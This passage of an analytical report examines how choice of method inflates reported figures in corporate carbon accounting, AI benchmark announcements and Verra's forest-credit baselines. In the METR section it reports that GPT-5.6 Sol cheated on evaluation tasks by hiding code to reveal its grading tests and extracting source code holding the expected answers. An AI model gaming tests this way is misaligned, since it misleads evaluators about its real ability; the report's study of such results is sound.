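That estimate assumes certificates did not lead to extra renewable generation. Earlier research supports this for many certificates sold separately from the electricity, but the assumption is weaker for long-term contracts that help finance new plants. The results show that the choice of convention can determine whether companies appear to be on track. Because the target-setting rules accepted market-based figures, the results do not show why companies used them.

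### Data centres and the Gemini estimate

The gap between market-based and location-based emissions is very large for some data-centre operators. An analysis by *The Guardian* (2024) found that Meta's official electricity emissions for 2022 were 273 tonnes, while its data centres alone had location-based emissions of more than 3.8 million tonnes. Google's *Environmental Report* (2025) lists about 3.1 million tonnes under the market-based method and about 11 million under the location-based method for 2024, a smaller ratio than Meta's. Both companies published both figures, so any methodology shopping would be in which one they emphasise.

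Google also used the market-based method to estimate the emissions from a prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the median text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours and emits 0.03 grams of CO2-equivalent. About 0.02 grams came from electricity and most of the rest from manufacturing the hardware.

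At Google's location-based average of roughly 0.35 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would account for about 0.08 grams, and the total would be about 0.09 grams. The choice of convention therefore cuts the prompt's reported emissions to about a third. The energy estimate of 0.24 watt-hours is the same under either convention, so it is better for comparing how efficiently two AI systems run.

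### The dispute over hourly matching

Under the GHG Protocol's current rules, companies can generally match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year. The organisation has proposed that certificates should instead come from the same hour the company used the electricity, and from a grid that could have delivered it. It consulted on the proposal from October 2025 to January 2026 and published a summary of the responses later in 2026. It planned to publish the final standard in 2027, so reports in 2026 still use the 2015 rules.

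The change to hourly matching could greatly increase the emissions reported by buyers of solar certificates. Suppose the data centre uses half of its 100 GWh by day and half by night, and buys certificates for 100 GWh of solar power, all generated during the day. Under annual matching, its market-based emissions are zero. Under hourly matching, the certificates cover only the 50 GWh used by day, and the 50 GWh used at night adds 20,000 tonnes at the grid average.

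Supporters of hourly matching argue that a company should not be able to count midday solar power against emissions from a gas plant that supplies it at midnight. Hourly matching would also reward storage and power sources that run at night. In modelling at Princeton University, annual matching did little to reduce emissions from the whole electricity system, while hourly matching reduced them more, at a higher cost to buyers.

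Opponents say the rule would be expensive, that many companies lack hourly data, and that some would respond by buying less clean power. To address the lack of data, the proposal would let companies estimate their hourly use from standard profiles and would exempt smaller companies. Others argue that companies should be free to pay for renewable power wherever it displaces the most coal and gas, even on a distant grid.

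Large technology companies disagree about which method to use. Google has promoted hourly matching and aims to run on carbon-free power around the clock, while Amazon and Meta belong to a group that prefers to count the emissions a project avoids. Each position suits the company's existing purchasing strategy. Companies with a stake in the result are therefore helping to decide which methods the rules will permit, though this does not make either argument wrong.

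## AI developers' published scores compared with independent runs

The re-scoring experiments show how far a developer could move a score, but not how often developers do so. If developers regularly picked flattering settings, their published scores should be higher than the ones outsiders get for the same models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that most scores for leading models come from their developers, and that independent checks follow weeks to months after release.

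### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test, with scores from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
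|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large (outside evaluator) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare and found no evidence that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores.

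However, testing one model at a time can detect only large exaggerations. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a difference has to exceed about 5 points to be significant. If a developer had inflated its score by 3 points, the test would have detected it only about one time in five.

Combining the models gives a more sensitive test. Excluding Mistral leaves seven developers, six of which published a higher score than Epoch measured. Across all seven, published scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0, which gives a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.1. Average inflation of 5 points is therefore very unlikely, but the data are compatible with no inflation or with 2 points.

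Epoch's standard errors are probably too large for comparing its scores with the developers'. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and chance in which questions were included would by itself produce an error of about 2 to 3 points on a test of that size. Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so much of that error should cancel out in the difference between their scores. A question-by-question comparison might show that the small overall difference between the two sets of scores is real, but it would require the developers' result on each question.

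Even if developers' scores are consistently higher than independent ones, the cause could be innocent. Developers know which sampling settings suit their models, and an outsider may run a model through a badly configured service. Epoch treats its own score as correct and acknowledges that its test would not detect any bias in its own method.

The tilt is also close to the average gain in Parupudi's experiment, where the best of 26 settings beat the reference setting by 1.4 points. Most developers may have little to gain from methodology shopping on a multiple-choice test, so honest-looking scores on GPQA Diamond are weak evidence that scores are honest on tests where the gains are larger.

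Older multiple-choice results did not always agree so well. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites a 2023 case in which Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8% on MMLU with five worked examples, while outside researchers measured 65.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error cannot explain the 6.6-point gap, but a difference in prompts, scoring or model version could explain it.

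### Larger gaps on coding tests

Developers have more choices on agent tests because they also choose the scaffold. Two blogs relay much larger gaps on SWE-bench Verified. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's scaffold, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI reported. According to Live in the Future, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in a run by the testing company Vals AI, compared with the 72% to 75% that xAI reported.

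Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in scores, since the standard error of a score near 70% on 500 tasks is about 2 points. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the tasks but calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. Both blogs attribute the difference to the scaffold, which is plausible, although neither comparison held everything else constant.

The independent score also depends on the evaluator's choices. When Epoch upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, models' scores rose significantly, so the same published figure would have looked more inflated before the upgrade than after it. An 8-point gap may mean that OpenAI reported the best of several scaffolds, or that Epoch's scaffold still did not suit the model. The two cases also attracted attention because the gaps were large, so they are weak evidence of how common such gaps are. A better test would compare every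 major developer's figure with a run in the same scaffold, as Epoch's GPQA study did for a simpler benchmark.

Gaps of this size matter for rankings. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 254 submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards. Results for the same model differed by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds, while only 8.8 points separated the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified. None of the 29 differences between neighbouring entries in that top thirty was significant in a test that considers only the tasks one system solved and the other did not. A developer could therefore climb several places by finding a slightly better setting, and readers could not tell the improvement from luck.

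Reruns can also differ from published scores when the publisher had no obvious reason to shop for a method. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce results for three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM. On one benchmark, the official run and the new run used different examples, though both sets were selected with the same recipe. On another, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty responses, which scored zero, while the new run produced text and scored slightly higher.

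### Choosing which tests to publish

Developers choose which benchmarks to publicise as well as how to run them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced models in 2025. Its dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 139 releases and 231 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

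Some of this variety reflects differences between the products. The dataset includes models that generate images, audio and video, and a coding test is irrelevant to a video model. The dataset also covers only announcements, so a score missing from a blog post may appear in the model's technical documentation. But developers also promote their own benchmarks, and OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created.

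A developer can make its model look better by choosing which test results to publish, even if every published score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and their scores on 20 tests differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each model will lead on about ten tests. If one developer publishes only the tests its model won, readers will see it lead by an average of about 2.4 points.

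An independent rerun of those ten tests would confirm every score. If the developer had instead picked a flattering setting for each test, the rerun would give lower scores on average. Comparisons like Epoch's can therefore detect inflated scores but not a selective list of tests. They are easiest to make for popular benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, which was the second most popular in the dataset. Outsiders are less likely to check a score on a test that only one developer uses.

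Whether choosing the test counts as methodology shopping depends on the claim. If a developer claims that its model is the best at coding, picking a coding benchmark by its result is methodology shopping, because each benchmark is one way to measure coding ability. If the developer claims only that the model scored 80% on a named benchmark, the choice of benchmark cannot inflate the number, but the choice of settings can. Benchmarking-Cultures-25 contains little information about settings, because Baack and colleagues generally treated variants such as a single-attempt score and an unlabelled score as the same benchmark.

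Readers cannot compare two models if the developers report different tests, or the same test under different settings. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, whose developers report no score on GPQA Diamond. The developers may never have run the test, or may have run it and not published the result.

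### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, the public ranking examined in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. Companies could enter unreleased versions under false names and did not have to publish those versions' scores.

The researchers found that Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4. The total was 43 including the separate ranking for image tasks. Google tested 10, and the start-up Reka tested one. The researchers could not see these versions' final scores, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to pick the highest scorer but not that it did so. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

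To measure the possible gain from testing several versions of a model, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their figures conflict. The paper's summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

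In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, objects that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena also says that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many versions as capacity allowed. It says it had helped Cohere test nine versions since the start of 2025, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

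LMArena correctly adds that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its highest score. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. With that standard error, the highest of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average, by the best-of-k formula. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible if each version has received more votes.

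New votes also reduce the inflation. If a version's first 3,000 votes overstate its score by 11 points and the next 3,000 are unbiased, the combined score is about 5.5 points too high. This helps readers who look at the ranking months later more than those who read about it on launch day. If more than 10 versions had been in private testing at once, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 votes from after the release.

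LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. Some of the gain from testing many versions is real, unlike the gain from scoring one model in many ways. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the votes add random error with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest scorer among 27 versions will beat the mean by about 45 points, of which about 36 reflect a better model and 9 reflect luck. Customers benefit only if the company releases the version that earned the score, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the leaderboard did not guarantee this.

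### What the papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to choose between two published SWE-bench Verified scores that were about ten points apart, although the reports named the same model. The reports used different scaffolds, and the label for the official scaffold's version had since changed. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still did not know which score to cite.

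They then audited 12 well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four for simpler tests. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark version, the scaffold, the sampling settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. They left out the scaffold for the simpler tests. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the papers on simpler tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models or a permanent identifier for the software environment.

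When a paper omits costs, readers may not be able to tell that its method favoured the model. An accuracy of 70%, for example, could come from one attempt at each task or from picking the best of a thousand. The audit found omissions but no false statements. It was a small pilot with one auditor. It covered papers by the benchmarks' creators, so it does not measure how much AI developers disclose when they launch a model.

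Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports from launches of models whose weights are public. Only eight reports reran the competing models under one setup, while 22 took some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. Eight of the 40 included a third-party evaluation. Language models extracted these figures and no human checked them, although a program confirmed that the supporting quotations were genuine. The sample left out models without a linked paper, which are probably less well documented.

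Methodology shopping can affect a rival's score whether a developer copies the published score or reruns the rival's model. A copied score reflects whatever settings the rival chose, and in a rerun the developer may give the rival's model worse settings than it gives its own. Publishing both scores would let readers see how much the choice between copying and rerunning mattered.

When a report leaves out the settings, outsiders cannot test for methodology shopping by ranking the developer's choice against the alternatives. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 76% on a 500-task benchmark, and an outsider gets 68%, 71%, 74% and 76% under four reasonable settings. If the developer reports using the fourth setting, the outsider can record that it picked the most favourable of the four. If the report gives no settings, the developer may have used the fourth, or it may have used the third and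 had a lucky run.

Even a complete description of the chosen setting does not show how many other settings the developer tried. Researchers could count Meta's private versions because Meta tested them on a public website. When a company runs a benchmark on its own computers, outsiders need its internal records to find out how many scores it compared before publishing one.

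## AI launch claims whose number depended on the setting

Comparisons across many models can measure how far published scores exceed independent ones, but seeing how a company arrives at a flattering figure and defends the choice requires looking at individual launches. Individual launches can't show how common the practice is, because people mostly write about the ones where the numbers look odd. In most of the cases below, the developer had also disclosed the setting, often in a footnote, and companies that disclose nothing are harder to catch.

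### Gemini Ultra and 32 chains of reasoning

In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice test. Google called it the first model to beat human experts, who scored 89.8%, and compared its result with the 86.4% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4.

The two models were tested in different ways. GPT-4's score came from a prompt with five worked examples. For Gemini Ultra, Google sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question. If enough of them reached the same answer, Google used it. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without any reasoning.

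| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of reasoning, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Each model led by about 2.7 points under one of the settings. With five examples, Gemini Ultra also fell short of the human experts.

Google labelled the two methods in its launch comparison and gave all four scores in its technical report, *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023). It used the setting because Gemini Ultra was most accurate that way. According to an appendix to the report, Gemini Ultra scored only 85.0% with ordinary majority voting over the 32 chains and no fallback, whereas GPT-4 got its full gain from voting alone. Gemini Ultra would therefore have scored below GPT-4 if Google had given both models 32 chains and used ordinary majority voting.

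### Grok 3 and the 64-sample vote

In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. The chart showed two Grok 3 reasoning models ahead of o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model on that test.

The top of each Grok bar showed the score from a majority vote over 64 answers, which was 93.3% for the larger model. For o3-mini-high, xAI showed only the score from single attempts. On single attempts, o3-mini-high beat both Grok models. Voting often raises mathematics scores because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so o3-mini-high would probably have gained from it too.

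xAI had disclosed the difference by drawing the gain from voting in a lighter shade and labelling it. OpenAI employees still objected, and an article carried by BusinessGhana later listed the accusation that the charts were misleading among several recent benchmark disputes. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. It had, but those charts compared OpenAI's models with each other. His reply is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't make the bars for Grok and o3-mini-high comparable.

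### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit for that level.

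OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, claims in its opening paragraph that Astra "saturates" this benchmark with a score of 99.9%. The results table compares that score with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort, on games it keeps private. The scores and costs (to the nearest thousand dollars) come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

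| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

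Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Comparing both models on that harness reduces Astra's lead from 92 points to 55, which is still a very large improvement.

Another problem with the Opus 5 comparison is that ARC Prize ran Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, because the testing window was short (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Astra scored 54.8% at high effort in the Standard harness, but the two companies' "high" settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning.

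OpenAI's 99.9% is also the best of the six Provider Adapter results. The company states below its table that scores are the maximum at any effort. This choice made little difference, since the six results average 98.3%. Reporting the maximum may explain a discrepancy that Forlini (2026) described in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave the score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at max effort. OpenAI said adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal.

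OpenAI disclosed in the first footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and said the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote does not include the 62.7% or the fact that the other models' scores came from a different harness.

*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces ARC Prize's launch-day post, which gave 63% first and then 99% "via a new provider adapter harness". Some readers noticed the difference at once, including the programmer Simon Willison, who quoted both scores and both costs. But TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

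The claim that Astra had matched humans depends on the harness too. OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". ARC Prize calculated that percentage from the max-effort run in the Provider Adapter harness. It also wrote that it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

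### What the two harnesses keep

A game can last hundreds of turns, and the harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier thinking they carry from one turn to the next.

OpenAI had described the problem five weeks before the launch in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

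Suppose a model infers on turn 40 that stepping on a blue tile opens a door. In the Standard harness, that inference carries over to turn 41 only if the model wrote it in its visible reply. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model's reasoning also carries over. When the conversation grows too long, compaction summarises it.

With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings, so readers cannot tell which one raised the score more.

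The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the private ones. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. If the new settings that produced the 38.3% had raised Sol's private score in the same proportion, it would have been about 22%, lower than Opus 5's.

In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), an odd result that fits OpenAI's explanation. Without private reasoning, the model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. But each score comes from a single run, so some of the gap could be chance.

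### Whether memory belongs to the model or the test

OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning during training and have access to it in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that erases this reasoning measures a situation few customers face. Any developer who uses the company's API can also use the settings, which made the runs cheaper.

OpenAI could also point to the comparison with humans. ARC Prize says it tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI. But human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage that human players didn't have.

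ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It believes a future AGI should be able to succeed this way. On this view, knowing what to remember is part of the ability being tested, and a company's software should not do it for the model. A minimal interface also lets ARC Prize treat every company's models alike. Outsiders can read the notes a model writes in the Standard harness, but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserves.

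François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had already accepted much of OpenAI's case in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue". He thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

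Both positions are reasonable, but neither supports the comparison in OpenAI's table. If managing context is part of the model, Sol and Opus 5 should also have had their own companies' context features. If it is part of the test, Astra's score is 62.7%. Rivals' scores can also change a great deal with the harness. TNW reports that Nvidia built one with which Opus 5 cleared every level, though a harness built for these games would not meet Chollet's standard.

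The July post also gives unusually direct evidence about motive. OpenAI wrote that it examined the harness after being puzzled by Sol's low score. It added that low scores on a public benchmark had surprised it before, and that it had also traced those to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. OpenAI had good grounds for the correction, since it already used both settings in its products. But a company that investigates only disappointing scores will miss errors that raise its scores, so its published scores will be too high on average even if every correction is right.

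### Other footnotes and revisions at the same launch

In one case in OpenAI's table, the setting lowered the score of the older model, Sol. The company built a cybersecurity test from 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI called the 5.5% an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which it said customers would not face, and wrote that Sol had reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. With that figure, Astra's score is 3.4 times Sol's rather than about seven times.

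In archived copies of the announcement, Forlini found that Sol's score was 5.5% at first and 11.5% later. OpenAI told her it was considering a return to 5.5% because the higher result came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Of the two explanations, one implies that 5.5% is too low for the product on sale, and the other implies that 11.5% is too high.

Other scores also changed. Astra's rate of false claims on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some revisions helped rivals, such as those that raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

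OpenAI attributed the revisions to fixes and said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to maximise the score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation for the false-claims test did not even give the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on evaluation, was not surprised by the changes, because settings often still change in the last days before a launch.

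The reversals fit Chen's account better than a deliberate search for high scores, since a company that had found a flattering number would have little reason to withdraw it. But they show that OpenAI had more than one defensible figure for the same table entry, of which readers would have seen only one without the archived copies.

According to another footnote, OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, with an extra instruction to write clean code and follow the existing project's conventions. OpenAI stated that it had not optimised this prompt for the test. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, compared with 47.5% for Sol. The footnote applies only to Astra, so the instruction may account for some of the improvement. Even with the instruction, Astra scored slightly below Claude Fable 5 (53.5%) and Opus 5 (53.4%).

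### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files or filling in forms. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 72.6%, Opus 5 scores 70.2% and Sol scores 65.7%.

These are partial scores, so a model earns credit for the parts of a task it completes. An evaluator could instead count only the tasks that the model finishes. If c is the share of tasks finished and q is the average credit on the rest, then

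partial score = c + (1 − c) × q

Astra's 72.6% is therefore consistent with very different completion rates. If it earned an average of 30% credit on unfinished tasks, it finished about 61% of all tasks. If the average was 60%, it finished about 32%. The launch table doesn't include completion rates, so readers cannot work out which figure is closer.

The choice of scoring rule could also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 80% of the way through every task, and model B finishes 60% of tasks but makes no progress on the others. With partial credit, A scores 80% and B scores 60%. If only finished tasks count, A scores 0% and B still scores 60%.

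OpenAI labelled the scores as partial in the table, but the main text said only that Astra scored 72.6%. It did not explain why it preferred partial credit. Partial credit makes sense on long tasks, because if only finished work counts, a model that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that fails at the first. But someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised needs to know how often it finishes.

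All three figures in the table are based on partial credit and the same subset of tasks, those that work offline, so in that respect the comparison is fair. It is misleading to compare one of these figures with a completion rate from another company's announcement. OpenAI notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading when it reported results for Fable 5.1. For Claude's scores in its own table, OpenAI used results that the benchmark's creators had produced under the official settings.

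### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, faced a larger choice in June 2026 and published every result. It had set out to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

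p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where H is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H, the chance is one half. The estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks. If a model fails few of them, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the range that METR tested, and H becomes an extrapolation.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts.

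| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same attempts by the same model. Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both problems but left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

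METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models. It also warned that the wording of its own prompts and task instructions could affect how often a model cheats.

METR had a standard rule before it tested Sol, so readers can see that it did not choose the 11.3-hour figure afterwards. They can also see how much the rule mattered, since a developer that wanted an impressive number could have reported 270 hours and explained in a footnote that it had counted every task the model passed.

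METR was not fully independent of OpenAI, whose model it tested. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR wrote that it changed no conclusions because of their review. It also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

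## What happened when the choice was narrowed

Verra no longer lets developers of forest projects calculate their own baselines, which restricts the choice of method more than most rule-makers have elsewhere. Quality labels just reward projects that use an approved method, and AI evaluators mostly rely on shared software and disclosure.

### Forest baselines that developers no longer set

In November 2023, Verra released VM0048 to replace the four older methods for projects that prevent unplanned deforestation, such as clearing by small farmers. Under VM0048, developers do not pick a reference region. Verra's contractors measure how much forest a whole country, state or province lost over about ten years, and the yearly average becomes the area's baseline for the next six years. They then map the risk of deforestation, and each project gets the share of the expected loss that falls on its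 land. Verra has third parties review the data and maps before projects can use them.

Suppose a state has 10 million hectares of forest and has lost an average of 100,000 hectares a year. A project covering 100,000 hectares at average risk would get a baseline of 1,000 hectares a year. If its land is mapped at a fifth of the average risk, the baseline falls to 200. Under the older methods, a developer who found an acceptable reference region with a 2% annual loss could have claimed 2,000.

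The state's total does not depend on the map, so a map that assigns more deforestation to one place must assign less to another. A developer therefore cannot raise its baseline by choosing a different forecasting model. During the public consultation, the developer BioCarbon Partners asked Verra to let projects apply the rules themselves, arguing that local knowledge would improve the results. Verra declined because it wanted results to be comparable across projects.

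### Estimated cuts in credits

By mid-April 2026, Verra had not issued any credits under VM0048, according to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026). The available evidence came from researchers who applied the method to existing projects.

The most informative test is Pankhurst's master's thesis at Bangor University, *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*. Pankhurst applied VM0048 to Colombian projects that other researchers had already evaluated against similar unprotected forest. The new baselines were 59% to 94% lower than the old ones (80% on average), and the resulting forecasts of avoided deforestation were close to the independent estimates.

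Credits would fall by a larger percentage than the baselines did. If a project's baseline drops 80%, from 1,000 hectares to 200, and people clear 100 hectares, the credited area drops 89%, from 900 hectares to 100.

In Brazil the expected cuts are smaller. Calyx Global's preliminary analysis of 15 projects found that they would receive about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50% or more and some could lose 90%, while a few might gain slightly. *A first look at VM0048*, by Brady, Brady and colleagues, also predicts substantial cuts in four Brazilian states. In an earlier study, *Implication of the new VCS jurisdictional and nested REDD methodology on baselines*, Meena, Bhandari and Ghosh (2024) examined one project on each of four continents and found that three would receive far fewer credits.

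A 40% cut may not be enough, because the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues found that the average project had claimed 4.1 times as much avoided deforestation as independent evaluations supported. Correcting that would take a cut of about 76%. The Brazilian projects' claims may have been less inflated to begin with, and Calyx Global reports that Verra's new risk maps agree closely with its own. But Calyx Global and BeZero, where Brady and colleagues work, both sell ratings and judged the maps against their own models. Pankhurst's comparison is a stronger test because it uses outside evaluations.

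### The lowest score and a quality label

The Carbon Credit Quality Initiative (CCQI), which three environmental organisations set up to assess credits, gives VM0048 and all four older methods the same score, 1 out of 5, for how reliably they quantify emission reductions. But CCQI's *Avoided Unplanned Deforestation* describes VM0048 as a considerable improvement. CCQI expects the older methods to overestimate reductions by several hundred percent on average, and VM0048 by more than 30%.

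The scores are the same because 1 is the lowest score on the scale. CCQI (2024) gives a method a 1 if it will probably overestimate reductions by more than 30%, so overestimates of 40% and 400% get the same score. CCQI made its assessment before any project had used VM0048 and called the findings preliminary.

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body that sets quality standards for credits, was more favourable. In November 2024, it approved VM0048 and two methods for government-level forest programmes for its Core Carbon Principles label (Calyx Global, *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD*, 2024). A buyer could therefore find a method on the Integrity Council's approved list that had CCQI's lowest score. Developers who can choose which assessment to advertise can shop among assessments as well as methods.

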